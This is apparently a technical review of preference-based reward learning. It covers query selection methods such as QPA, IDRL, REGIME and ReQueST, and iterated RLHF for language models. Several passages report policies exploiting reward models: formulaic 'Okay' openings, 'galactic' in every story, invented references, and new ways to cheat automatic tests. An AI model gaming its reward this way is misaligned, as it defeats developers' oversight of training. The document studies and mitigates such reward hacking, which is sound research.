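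Hu and colleagues tested exploration in the choice of queries on locomotion tasks. They drew 20 or 50 per cent of the queries from the whole buffer, which might contain good behaviour that the policy has since abandoned, and performance fell. They argue that such queries find high-reward states only by chance. I would be careful about generalising this result. The buffer holds what earlier and mostly worse policies did, so the test is evidence against labelling the policy's past behaviour. It provides little evidence about labelling states that no policy has reached yet, whether those are better or more dangerous than anything in the buffer.

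The labeller in these tests was a script that compared the true rewards of the two clips and never made a mistake. This probably favours QPA, because two recent clips from the same policy can look very similar, and a person would find them harder to rank than a script does. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that pairs from a very small buffer may be too alike to be informative. They also ran one small test with people, in which two labellers gave 100 comparisons on the cheetah task, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The test also revealed a fault in the script, which measured only forward speed and so ranked a cheetah that slid along lying down above one that stood still. People ranked them the other way round, and the cheetah trained on their answers ran more naturally.

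When labels follow the policy, the reward model is fitted to the states that one policy visits during training. It can work well for that policy, but the developer should not expect to reuse it for another. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, new agents failed when trained on frozen reward models whose labels came from an earlier agent's play. QPA draws its labels from an even narrower range of behaviour.

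### Repeated rounds for language models

Developers of language models have usually alternated between labelling and training the policy in a few large rounds. Bai and colleagues (2022) were the first to do so, according to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). Their reward models were poorly calibrated on high-scoring responses, which they blamed on having too few labels for such responses. A better policy could generate more of these responses to label. Meta also collected preferences in successive rounds for Llama 2, its 2023 chat model.

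To test whether the later rounds helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on the same number of comparisons, one using only the initial collection and the other including some from later rounds. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy. Wolf and colleagues tracked the effect from round to round on a smaller scale. A 410-million-parameter policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better one. They trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on those choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds in this way, each time sampling new pairs from the policy produced by the previous round.

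After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences. This held even when the final reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, so the improvement came from which responses were labelled, not how many. Wolf and colleagues ran this version only four times, however, instead of their usual eight. Pooling the labels from all four rounds worked better still, presumably in part because there were more labels. The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

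More recent work updates the reward model continually. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates, holding one model fixed while the other trains. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, update both in every training step, on mathematics problems. The policy writes 16 answers to a problem, and the reward model scores them. A rule-based checker picks out one that it accepts as correct (in a test, 96 per cent of the answers it accepted really were), an assistant model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the reward model trains to score the first above the second. Hong and colleagues compared this with the same reward model left frozen. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the average accuracies over five benchmarks were:

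| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model | 42.7% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 42.2% |

Training with the frozen reward model left the policy far worse than it had started. Updating the reward model prevented this, although its accuracy on a standard test of answer-checking barely changed, from 89.4 per cent before reinforcement learning to about 89.7 per cent during it. That difference is too small to tell the two models apart. But using the checker without a reward model worked nearly as well. The checker also supplied the labels, which it can do only where answers are checkable. The wrong answers came from the assistant model too, so Hong and colleagues never showed the reward model the answers it had wrongly scored as correct.

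Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, use preferences instead of checkable answers, and update the reward model and a Gemma language model as each batch of choices arrives. They report that fewer than 20,000 labels matched the results of offline training on 200,000. Their algorithm also models its uncertainty about rewards and uses it to direct exploration, so the tenfold reduction in labels can't be attributed to fresh labels alone. They extrapolate that the reduction would reach a thousandfold at a million labels.

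Another option is to leave the reward model unchanged and correct its output. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a large language model read a sample of the policy's responses every five steps, look for bad habits that the reward model was encouraging, and write a penalty for each. A smaller model then checked every response against the current list and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each match. Averaged over the last 50 of 200 steps, the policy scored 3.84 on a benchmark of counselling conversations, compared with 3.39 without the penalties, and 60.8 on one of creative writing, compared with 56.0. Stopping the run without penalties at its best point would have given 3.69 and 58.9. Baldo and colleagues also tried retraining the reward model on the habits they had found, and report that this did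 not prevent new exploitation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach for tasks with automatic tests, which updated the judge's rubrics during the run as the model discovered new ways to cheat. In both cases language models did the labelling, which makes constant updates practical but limits the corrections to what those models can recognise.

### Labels that arrive after the damage

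Labels on the policy's own behaviour can only come after the behaviour, with a delay that depends on the labelling schedule. In Hu and colleagues' walking task, the labeller answered 10 queries every 20,000 steps, so a wrong reward could steer the policy for most of that interval before anyone could correct it. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling run without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. In the run with penalties, the share grew in the same way at first and started to fall only after a penalty specifically for this habit took effect.

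Their method can also miss rare behaviour. It checks two replies to each of 16 prompts and accepts a penalty only if the habit appears for at least two of the prompts. If a habit is spread evenly, a single check has about an 84 per cent chance of meeting this condition when the habit occurs in 10 per cent of replies, and about a 4 per cent chance when it occurs in 1 per cent.

This delay is tolerable when one instance of the behaviour does little harm. For example, a policy can open a few thousand replies with "Okay" during training without hurting anyone. Over-optimised behaviour mostly becomes common by being rewarded repeatedly, and as it becomes common, labellers see more of it. This is why Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary exploitation while labelling continued.

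If a single mistake could be irreversible, the developer has to run the loop in a simulator, have people approve actions before the agent takes them, or, as Reddy and colleagues did, get labels on synthetic trajectories before the agent acts.

### Policies that stop varying

A comparison teaches the reward model only about the ways in which two options differ. If a labeller prefers A to B, the update to the reward model's weights is proportional to

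$$\big(1-P(A\succ B)\big)\,\big(\nabla R_A-\nabla R_B\big),$$

where $\nabla R$ is the change in the weights that would most quickly raise that option's score. Whatever A and B share largely cancels. In Baldo and colleagues' ordinary creative-writing run, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. Labellers could have compared those stories all day without lowering the reward for "galactic", because both stories in each pair had it.

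Casper and colleagues warn that once a policy no longer produces diverse alternatives, errors in the reward model become hard to correct with feedback. Wolf and colleagues saw this happen in an experiment. When they carried the policy over from one round to the next, it over-optimised in the first two rounds and did not recover. The average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model received new labels each time. They attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's choices had become too predictable for further training to change much. When they restarted the policy from its original weights in each round, the gold reward improved with every round. When they started it partway between the original weights and the latest ones, it recovered on average, but not in the runs that had over-optimised most.

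Restarting is therefore a good default, and Wolf and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues did it too. However, each round discards anything useful the policy learned in the previous one. The formula above suggests a less drastic measure, which is to pair some of the current responses with responses from the original policy, though Wolf and colleagues did not test this. Labellers would then compare some stories that contain "galactic" with stories that don't, so their choices could count against the word.

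### Mistakes that keep the policy away

Casper and colleagues raise a deeper problem with training the reward model and the policy jointly. The reward model influences what the policy does, which determines the reward model's next training data. As a result, features whose reward is overestimated become more common in the labelled data, and those whose reward is underestimated disappear from it.

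Labelling the states that the policy visits as it learns helps correct overestimates, because labellers see the behaviour that the reward model overvalues, but it doesn't correct underestimates in the same way. In the earlier example, a policy that truly earns 0.9 per step loses to a rival worth 0.5 because the reward model values the better policy at only 0.4. If labelling follows the policy, labellers then see only the rival's behaviour, so no new label corrects the underestimate.

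To escape, the policy has to try things that the reward model does not favour. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus for states on which several reward models disagree. The policy maximises

$$\bar r(s,a)+\beta_t\,\sigma(s,a),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0(1-\rho)^t,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of three reward models' predictions, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\beta_t$ shrinks as training goes on. Disagreement suggests that labellers have judged few similar states. The bonus sends the policy there, its trajectories enter the store from which the queries come, and a label settles the matter.

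Pace and colleagues subtract disagreement from the reward, whereas Liang and colleagues add it. Both choices are reasonable in their settings. Pace and colleagues had a fixed set of recorded trajectories and wanted a final policy that would not rely on doubtful rewards. Liang and colleagues could let the agent try something and then ask about it. A bonus for uncertainty would be reckless wherever the uncertain states might be dangerous.

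Liang and colleagues tested the bonus with PEBBLE on six simulated manipulation tasks, again with a scripted labeller. On all six, PEBBLE did at least as well with the bonus and half the comparisons as it did without the bonus and with all of them. For example, it succeeded in sweeping an object into a hole 90 per cent of the time with the bonus and 5,000 comparisons, and 80 per cent of the time with 10,000 comparisons and no bonus. Each task had only five runs, and some standard deviations were 40 points or more, so the difference on any one task is weak evidence, but the direction is consistent across tasks. On the tasks where Liang and colleagues checked, the reward models trained with the bonus were also closer to the true reward.

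This can be reconciled with Hu and colleagues' finding that exploratory queries waste labels, because Hu and colleagues varied which old clips the labeller saw, while Liang and colleagues vary where the policy goes. If the policy itself moves to an uncertain state, clips of that state are both recent and informative. Hu and colleagues draw the same distinction, and found that QPA did worse when they removed the part of its learning algorithm that encourages varied actions.

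The bonus is a partial remedy. Suppose three reward models predict 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 for a policy that is truly worth 0.9, and all predict 0.5 for its rival. The standard deviation for the better policy is 0.245, so the bonus ranks it first only if $\beta_t$ is above 0.41. Liang and colleagues started $\beta_t$ at 0.05, which is enough to decide between policies with nearly equal predictions but not to correct a large underestimate. If all three models underrate the better policy equally, its bonus is zero.

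Collecting new labels as the policy learns also cannot fix the labellers' own mistakes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cautions that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on a new, better hidden form of reward hacking. For example, if nobody looks up the references, a policy that invents plausible ones will win comparisons in every round, and each round of labels will raise the reward for inventing them.

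### How often to ask

Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off in how often to collect new labels. Waiting too long between rounds lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. If the rounds are too close together, the policy has barely changed, so the new pairs resemble the old ones, and the developer has not yet made full use of the labels already paid for.

A fixed number of training steps is a crude interval between rounds of labelling, since the policy may change quickly at some stages of training and slowly at others. One alternative is to measure the current policy's KL divergence from the last policy whose responses were labelled. At a divergence of 2, a response from the current policy is typically about 7 times as probable under that policy as under the labelled one. At 10 the factor is about 22,000, and the labels provide little information about the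 current policy's responses. Casper and colleagues also suggest tracking disagreement between reward models. Both signals can be measured without new labels, but a harmless change in style can cause a large divergence, and reward models can all make the same mistake.

A more direct check is to use the new labelled pairs, before retraining, to measure the old reward model's pairwise accuracy under the current policy. This requires no extra labels if the pairs are a random sample of the policy's behaviour rather than a selection of the hardest ones. If accuracy has held up since the last round of labelling, the developer can wait longer before the next one. If it has dropped, the last interval was too long. With only 10 pairs, as in each session of Hu and colleagues' walking task, the standard error is about 13 points at an accuracy of 80 per cent, so the developer would have to combine several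 sessions to get a useful estimate.

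## Can the states be chosen before the policy is trained?

If labelling follows the policy, people must be available throughout training, and they may never see good behaviour that the reward model undervalues. A developer who could choose every comparison in advance would avoid both problems. Nobody knows beforehand which states the final policy will visit, but a developer can find out what the agent is able to do and then choose comparisons that help predict the return of every policy it might learn. Statisticians call this *experimental design*, which means choosing in advance a set of measurements that together reveal as much as possible about some unknown quantities.

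### Comparisons in every direction

Zhan and colleagues apply experimental design to reward learning in REGIME. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows how to calculate. For the racing car, these might be speed and contact with grass:

$$r(s,a) = \theta_{\text{speed}}\cdot\text{speed} + \theta_{\text{grass}}\cdot\text{grass},$$

where only the weights $\theta$ are unknown. Adding up the features along a trajectory, and averaging over the trajectories a policy produces, gives the policy's *expected features*, a vector $\phi(\pi)$. The policy's return is $\theta^\top\phi(\pi)$, so two policies differ in return by $\theta^\top(\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi'))$. (Zhan and colleagues also let the weights vary from one time step to the next, which makes the vectors longer but does not alter the idea.)

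The method has six steps:

1. Explore the environment without any reward, and use the recordings to estimate a model of its transitions.
2. With that model, find the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. Add them to a list, and repeat until the list has $N$ pairs.
3. Run both policies of each pair in the real environment and record a trajectory from each.
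4. Have people compare all the pairs of trajectories.
5. Fit the weights to their answers with the Bradley–Terry model.
6. Find the policy with the highest predicted return.

No pair depends on the answer to another, so any number of labellers can work at the same time.

The selection in step 2 depends on a matrix $\Sigma$ that records which directions the list already covers. It starts as a multiple of the identity matrix. Writing $x$ for the difference in expected features between two policies, REGIME picks the pair with the highest score

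$$\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x},\qquad x=\hat\phi(\pi)-\hat\phi(\pi'),$$

and then adds $xx^\top$ to $\Sigma$. Because the score uses the inverse of $\Sigma$, a direction scores lower the more often it has come up. If the answers were numerical ratings with normally distributed errors, the score would be proportional to the remaining standard deviation of the predicted difference in return. The rule therefore picks the two policies whose difference in return is hardest to predict.

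Suppose that $\Sigma$ starts as the identity matrix, and that the list already has nine pairs that differ by 1 in speed and by 0 in grass. Each pair adds 1 to the top left entry:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Some possible next pairs would score as follows.

| Difference in speed | Difference in grass | Score |
|---|---|---|
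| 1 | 0 | $\sqrt{0.1}$ = 0.32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.26 |

The rule picks a unit difference in grass over a unit difference in speed, and it would do so nine times before the two directions were level. The last row shows that the size of the difference also matters. The rule would still pick a very large difference in speed over a small difference in grass, because in a linear model a large difference gives a more precise estimate of the weight.

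Clips from careful drivers never differ in how much grass they cross, so the bottom right entry would stay at 1 no matter how many of these clips people compared. REGIME would therefore send a car onto the grass. Exploring this way also covers both policies in the regret bound, the best one and the one that training selects, without the developer having to know either. However, step 3 runs every chosen policy before anyone has told the agent what to avoid, which could be dangerous outside a simulator.

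### What the guarantee costs

To find a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, REGIME needs a number of comparisons of the order of

$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithms, the length of the trajectories and the bounds on the features and weights. Here $d$ is the number of features. Doubling the number of features quadruples the number of comparisons, and so does halving $\varepsilon$. The number of states doesn't appear, nor does anything else about the transitions.

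An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues requires people to compare every pair of trajectories it collects, including those it uses only to learn the transitions. Zhan and colleagues put the number of trajectories it needs at $(|S|^2|A|d+\kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. REGIME needs about as many trajectories, but people have to judge only the part that grows with $\kappa^2d^2$. For a grid of 100 squares with four moves and 10 features, the term that needs no labels, $|S|^2|A|d$, is 400,000 before dividing by $\varepsilon^2$.

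How much this saves depends on $\kappa$, which measures how little a comparison reveals when the answer is nearly certain. If a labeller picks the better trajectory with probability $p$, the answer changes with the difference in return at a rate of $p(1-p)$. $\kappa$ is the inverse of this rate for the largest possible difference, $r_{\max}$, and equals $2+e^{r_{\max}}+e^{-r_{\max}}$. (Zhan and colleagues print $2r_{\max}$ in the exponents, which is more than their definition requires.)

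| $r_{\max}$ | Chance of picking the better trajectory | $\kappa$ | $\kappa^2d^2$ with 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 2,600 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 2.3 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 49 billion |

With $r_{\max}=1$, separating the labels from the exploration cuts the number of labels in the grid example by a factor of more than 150. With $r_{\max}=5$ it saves only 15 per cent, because most of the labels are then needed to learn the reward. These figures are upper bounds rather than forecasts, but the exponential growth with $r_{\max}$ has a real cause, which is that people who always prefer a good lap to a crash make the same choices whether the crash is worth −10 or −20.

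Zhan and colleagues reduce this constant with a second version of REGIME, in which labellers compare two actions in the same state. The chance of preferring an action depends on its *advantage*, which is the return it leads to minus the return from the best action, assuming the agent acts perfectly afterwards. An agent can often recover from a single bad action, so advantages may stay small even when returns are large. If no action lowers the return by more than 1, the constant is 5.1, even if the return of a whole trajectory can reach 10. But the labeller now has to know what perfect play would achieve from each state, which is hard. The method also learns advantages instead of rewards, and the advantages stop being correct if the environment changes.

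The guarantee requires an exploration procedure that works without rewards and returns a model of the environment that, for every policy under consideration, is accurate on average over the states that policy visits. Such procedures exist for small environments and for some structured larger ones. For linear MDPs, where the transitions are also linear in the features, Zhan and colleagues don't need the environment model. A policy's expected amount of a feature is the return it would earn if that feature were the reward, so they estimate it by policy evaluation on the exploration data.

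Finding the pair of policies with the highest score is harder. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, point out that it is unclear how to do this even in a small environment. Ordinary planning can work backwards from the last time step because a return is a sum over time steps. The score isn't such a sum, because the value of driving on grass at step 50 depends on how much the policy drives on grass at other times. With 100 squares and four moves, there are about $10^{60}$ policies that always take the same move in the same square, far too many to try. A developer could write down 1,000 candidate policies and score all 499,500 pairs, but the final policy would then be guaranteed only to be nearly as good as the best of the 1,000.

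### Labels that help to choose between good policies

REGIME uses labels to distinguish between policies that nobody would want to use. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) instead introduces IDRL, a method that selects labels that help to decide which of several plausibly optimal policies is best. In the paper's example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes are unknown. It can make only four moves, and the available foods are an apple, some corn, a cherry and a pear. Both routes that could be best pick up the cherry, and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs ratings for only the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function would request ratings for all four.

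IDRL keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and updates it after each answer. To find plausibly optimal policies, it uses *Thompson sampling*, which means it draws a reward function at random from this distribution and trains a policy on it. It repeats this several times (five, in most of the experiments). Each candidate policy is the best one for some reward function that the answers so far have not ruled out.

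The choice of query then takes two steps. Let $\hat G(\pi)$ be the uncertain return of policy $\pi$, $\Pi_c$ the set of candidates and $D$ the answers so far. IDRL first finds the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain,

$$\pi_1,\pi_2=\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'\in\Pi_c} H\big(\hat G(\pi)-\hat G(\pi')\mid D\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It then picks the query whose answer $\hat y$ should reduce that uncertainty most:

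$$q^*=\arg\max_{q} I\big(\hat G(\pi_1)-\hat G(\pi_2);\,(q,\hat y)\mid D\big).$$

$I$ is the information gain, or the expected fall in entropy. A query can be a rating of one state, a rating of a clip, or a comparison, and it doesn't have to involve anything that the two candidates do.

Both formulas become simple if the rewards follow a Gaussian process, which treats the rewards of any set of states as jointly normal and those of similar states as correlated. The first step then selects the pair of candidates whose difference has the largest variance, and the second selects the query that would leave the smallest variance. The remaining variance does not depend on the labeller's answer, so IDRL can calculate it before asking. When the reward is linear in known features, the first step uses the same inverse-matrix score as REGIME, but applies it only to the candidates.

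Lindner and colleagues sought information about differences in return between policies. They decided against seeking information about which policy is best, because that would require a distribution over all policies and would use labels to choose between policies that are almost equally good.

### Where the methods disagree

For example, a robot might have to go through a hall and then into the left room, the right room or the cellar. Its beliefs about the rewards of these four places are independent normal distributions, and a label reveals a reward exactly. Only the left and right rooms are plausible destinations, because the cellar's predicted reward is more than five standard deviations below theirs. The variance of the difference between the left and right rooms' rewards is the sum of their variances, 4 + 1 = 5.

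| Place | Predicted reward | Standard deviation | Variance of the left–right difference after a label here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Left room | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Right room | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Cellar | −20 | 4 | 5 |

A method that only reduces uncertainty about the reward would label the cellar, then the hall. These labels would not help it choose which room to enter, so it would have to guess, losing 0.89 on average. IDRL would label the left room, then the right room, and choose correctly.

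If its matrix reflected these unequal variances, REGIME's rule would compare a trip to the left room with a trip to the cellar, since the difference between them has a variance of 20. It would never label the hall, which every policy passes through. It would label the cellar, however, and this is its main difference from IDRL. If the cellar is worth about −20, the label is wasted. If the prediction is badly wrong and the cellar is the best place in the house, REGIME's first comparison would probably reveal this, while IDRL would never label the cellar. IDRL can therefore leave a confident underestimate uncorrected, as can labelling that follows the policy.

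A label on the cellar could also become useful later, for example if both rooms were locked. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. The user, Alice, would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the program's reward until it picks the best flight on offer, a nonstop one for $7. She never thinks to penalise overnight flights, because the program has never wrongly picked one, and it later buys an overnight flight from a different list. The paper's method would have asked her to choose between two reward functions that lead to worse flights, one overnight for $6 and one by day for $8, and her choice would have revealed the missing penalty. In the paper's simulations, asking as few as five questions about small sets of reward functions led to better decisions in new environments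 than a method that learned only which reward function was best in the training environment. Lindner and colleagues designed IDRL for a single environment, and say that it may not be the best way to get a reward model that works in others.

### Twenty labels in a corridor

The clearest results for IDRL come from two simulated robots in a corridor, one that swims like a snake and one with four legs, called Ant. Each robot has to move forward and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rates clips of a noisy exploration policy that travels the whole corridor. The table gives the regret of policies trained on the reward model after 20 ratings, with a margin of error of 1 or less.

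| How the method chose clips | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Best chance of finding a higher reward | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidate policies found once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated after every rating | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing the most uncertain clips was slightly worse than choosing at random, which agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that seemingly informative queries may be about things the policy doesn't do. IDRL first selected clips near the start of the corridor, where the early policies were stuck, and then clips farther along as the policies improved. Its reward model was more accurate where accuracy mattered for the policy, but not necessarily overall.

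The corridor suits IDRL particularly well. The reward has 39 weights, three for each of 13 sections, so 20 ratings cannot determine them all and a method has to concentrate on some of them. In a driving simulator with only a few features, IDRL still did best, but its lead over plain uncertainty reduction was small. It also takes far more computing time, about 40 hours for either robot in the corridor against two or three for the other methods, because it repeatedly trains new candidate policies. The extra computing time is worthwhile when labels are expensive, as when surgeons provide them, but not when they cost a few pence each.

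### Random exploration and batches of labels

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep REGIME's matrix but avoid the intractable search over pairs of policies. They draw the weights from a normal distribution centred on the current estimate, with a covariance proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$, and train a policy on the resulting reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. In the racing example, with a scale of 1, the standard deviation is 0.32 for the speed weight and 1 for the grass weight. If the current estimate for grass is −0.5, about 31 per cent of the draws will give grass a positive weight, and the policies trained on them will drive on it. The agent therefore explores most where the comparisons have given the least information about the reward.

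Wu and Sun also explore by adding noise to the learned reward. They ask for a comparison of two trajectories only if two randomly drawn reward functions would disagree, on average, by more than a set amount about the difference in reward between the trajectories.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues save labels by choosing pairs of trajectories in batches. Their algorithm collects unlabelled pairs until labelling them all would increase the determinant of $\Sigma$ by a set factor (two in their experiments). A larger determinant means that a smaller volume of weights remains plausible. The algorithm then chooses pairs from the batch one at a time, always taking the one that raises the determinant most, and stops once the chosen pairs raise it as much as labelling the whole batch would have. Statisticians call a set of measurements that maximises this determinant *D-optimal*.

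For example, suppose the matrix starts as the identity, and a batch has nine pairs that differ by 1 in speed and one pair that differs by 1 in grass. Labelling each pair once would give a determinant of 10 × 2 = 20. The algorithm would instead alternate between speed and grass, and would reach 5 × 4 = 20 after seven labels, four on speed and three on grass. All three grass labels would be for the same pair, so the saving depends on labelling that pair repeatedly. Repeated labels help if labellers make independent mistakes, but not if they share the same misconception.

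Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that a version without batches finds a nearly optimal policy with on the order of $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, while REGIME needs $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$. If the omitted factors are equal and there are 10 features, this version needs about a fifteenth as many comparisons as REGIME when $r_{\max}$ is 5, but about twice as many when $r_{\max}$ is 1. For the batched version, they prove that the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of training rounds, so labellers can do their work in a few sittings. They do not prove that the batched version needs fewer labels in the worst case, and they cite a result that rules out any large saving in that case.

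Their experiments use Cartpole, in which a cart has to move left and right to keep a pole upright. A script answered the queries according to the true reward, making at most 150 comparisons over 30 rounds of five pairs of trajectories each. All versions did about as well as training on the true reward, and the version with D-optimal batches did best while using significantly fewer comparisons than the others. Ordinary training read the true reward 4,915,200 times, but this comparison exaggerates the method's advantage, because ordinary training has no need to limit how often it reads the reward. A more useful test would have been to label a random subset of each batch, of the same size as the D-optimal one. Without that test, it is unclear whether the choice of pairs mattered or the task just needed fewer labels than the other versions used. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that their tasks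 are simple and their feedback synthetic.

### Neural reward models

The proofs assume that the developer knows the features in advance, but a neural reward model learns its features partly from the labels that these methods are supposed to choose. The usual workaround is to treat the network's last layer as a linear model and everything below it as fixed features. The score then measures only differences that the network already represents, so it can help find known features that lack labels but not features that are missing. If the network gives a wet floor and a dry floor the same features, the difference $x$ and the score are both zero, and the method will never select a comparison between them.

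Preferring pairs with large differences also becomes less safe. If a reward is linear in speed, comparing a very slow car with a very fast one is the best way to find the weight. If people like a moderate speed and dislike both extremes, that comparison gives almost no information about the speeds in between. A neural network could represent such a preference, but it would need labels at moderate speeds to learn it. The answer for an extreme pair is also often nearly certain. When two trajectories differ in return by 5, the probability of each answer is about 38 times less sensitive to a small change in that difference than when the trajectories are equally good. REGIME's matrix still counts the pair as more informative because its difference is larger.

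Lindner and colleagues tested a neural version of IDRL with the last-layer method, which kept three candidate policies and updated them regularly instead of training new ones from scratch. On eight standard simulated-robot tasks, with 1,400 comparisons and five runs per task, it learned good policies faster on average than random selection or plain uncertainty reduction. On individual tasks, it was clearly better for a one-legged hopping robot, about the same for a walking one, and worse than random selection for a few others, including the running cheetah. It took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the alternatives. Part of the benefit came from having better clips to choose from, since performance usually fell when Lindner and colleagues stopped drawing queries from the candidate policies' behaviour.

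This is much weaker support than the corridor results, and it suggests that some of the ideas carry over to neural networks but the guarantees do not. A developer can ask what would change the choice between good policies without assuming a linear reward, by using a few policies trained on different plausible reward models. Batches also suit neural networks better than REGIME's single list, because the developer can recompute the features of all the stored trajectories after each batch of labels. Choosing every comparison before the first label arrives is the most doubtful part, because it works only if the developer already has features that distinguish everything people care about. A developer who tries any of these methods with a neural reward model should also train one on the same number of labels drawn at random from the same clips, since random selection sometimes did better in Lindner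 and colleagues' tests.

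## Should people label states that no agent has visited?

REGIME runs each policy it selects before anyone judges the policy, so a car has to drive on the grass before a labeller can mark grass as bad. Reddy and colleagues avoid this by using synthetic trajectories. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), is one way to pursue the accuracy on unvisited states that Leike and colleagues called for.

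Labels on unusual states can also distinguish between sets of values that lead to the same choices in ordinary states. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which the driver of a train can stay on the current track or switch to another. A driver who wants to minimise deaths and a driver who refuses to steer towards anyone will make the same choice if either track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it, so any number of labels on such cases will fit both sets of values. The two drivers disagree only when the other track has people on it, but fewer than the current track.

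### How ReQueST makes a query

ReQueST starts with unlabelled trajectories, which Reddy and colleagues collected with random policies. A generative model trained on these trajectories gives any trajectory $\tau$ a probability,

$$p(\tau)\propto p(s_0)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where the first factor covers the starting state and the others cover what follows each action. For images, the model also has an encoder, which compresses each picture to a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the numbers back into a picture.

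The ideal query is the one whose answer would most improve the deployed agent. To find it, the developer would have to work out the best policy after every possible answer to every possible query, and the developer might not know where the agent will start. ReQueST instead uses four simpler objectives and generates one trajectory for each.

| Objective | Error it is meant to find | Typical clip in Car Racing |
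|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty | States that the labels so far do not settle | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | Bad behaviour that the reward model scores as good | The car drives down the road and takes a bend |
| Low predicted reward | A wrong or incomplete notion of what is unsafe | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Novelty | Gaps in the labels that the uncertainty estimate misses | The car stays still |

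The reward model averages four classifiers trained on the same labels from different random starting weights. ReQueST measures uncertainty by how far each classifier's probabilities are from the average, in KL divergence. Suppose two classifiers give grass a 90 per cent chance of being unsafe and two give it 10 per cent, with the rest of the probability on "good". The average is 50 per cent, and each classifier is 0.37 away from it. If all four give grass a 90 per cent chance of being good, the distance is zero and the uncertainty query will not select grass. But grass has a high predicted reward in that case, so the reward-maximising query can still select it for labelling.

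The reward-maximising query performs much the same search as the final agent will, so it shows labellers in advance how the agent would exploit the reward model. The reward-minimising query could similarly expose good behaviour that the model scores as terrible, although Reddy and colleagues include it mainly because few of the labelled states would otherwise be unsafe. Only the uncertainty and novelty queries have a chance of finding good behaviour that the model scores as mediocre, such as the earlier policy with a true reward of 0.9 and a predicted reward of 0.4.

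To generate a query, ReQueST searches for the trajectory that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ is one of the four objectives. The weight $\lambda$ trades informative queries against realistic ones. Suppose one trajectory scores 5 on the objective and has a log-probability of −40, while another scores 2 and has a log-probability of −10. ReQueST picks the first if $\lambda$ is below 0.1 and the second if it is above. At $\lambda=0$, the search can put any state after any other. Reddy and colleagues write $\lambda=\infty$ for the opposite extreme, where the search chooses only the actions and the learned model fills in the states that follow.

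The labeller classes each step of the four trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe, the classifiers retrain on all the labels, and ReQueST generates new queries. The labeller can stop once the high-scoring trajectories are good, the low-scoring ones are bad, and the uncertain ones are hard for a person to classify too. The finished agent then plans by searching for the sequence of actions with the highest total predicted reward over a fixed number of steps. It takes the first action and plans again.

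### Digits, a trap and a racing car

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, with three random seeds for each, and used a program to label the states. They compared it with labelling real states from the training environment. In the two tasks with trajectories, the real states came from either a random policy or a planner that maximised reward under the current reward model.

In the first task, the agent had to identify handwritten digits. The real images available for labelling showed only the digits 5 to 9, and the test used 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better than labelling the real images, but its generative model had been trained on all ten digits, so it could produce the digits missing from those images. A developer who faces unfamiliar states will not usually have a generative model that already covers them.

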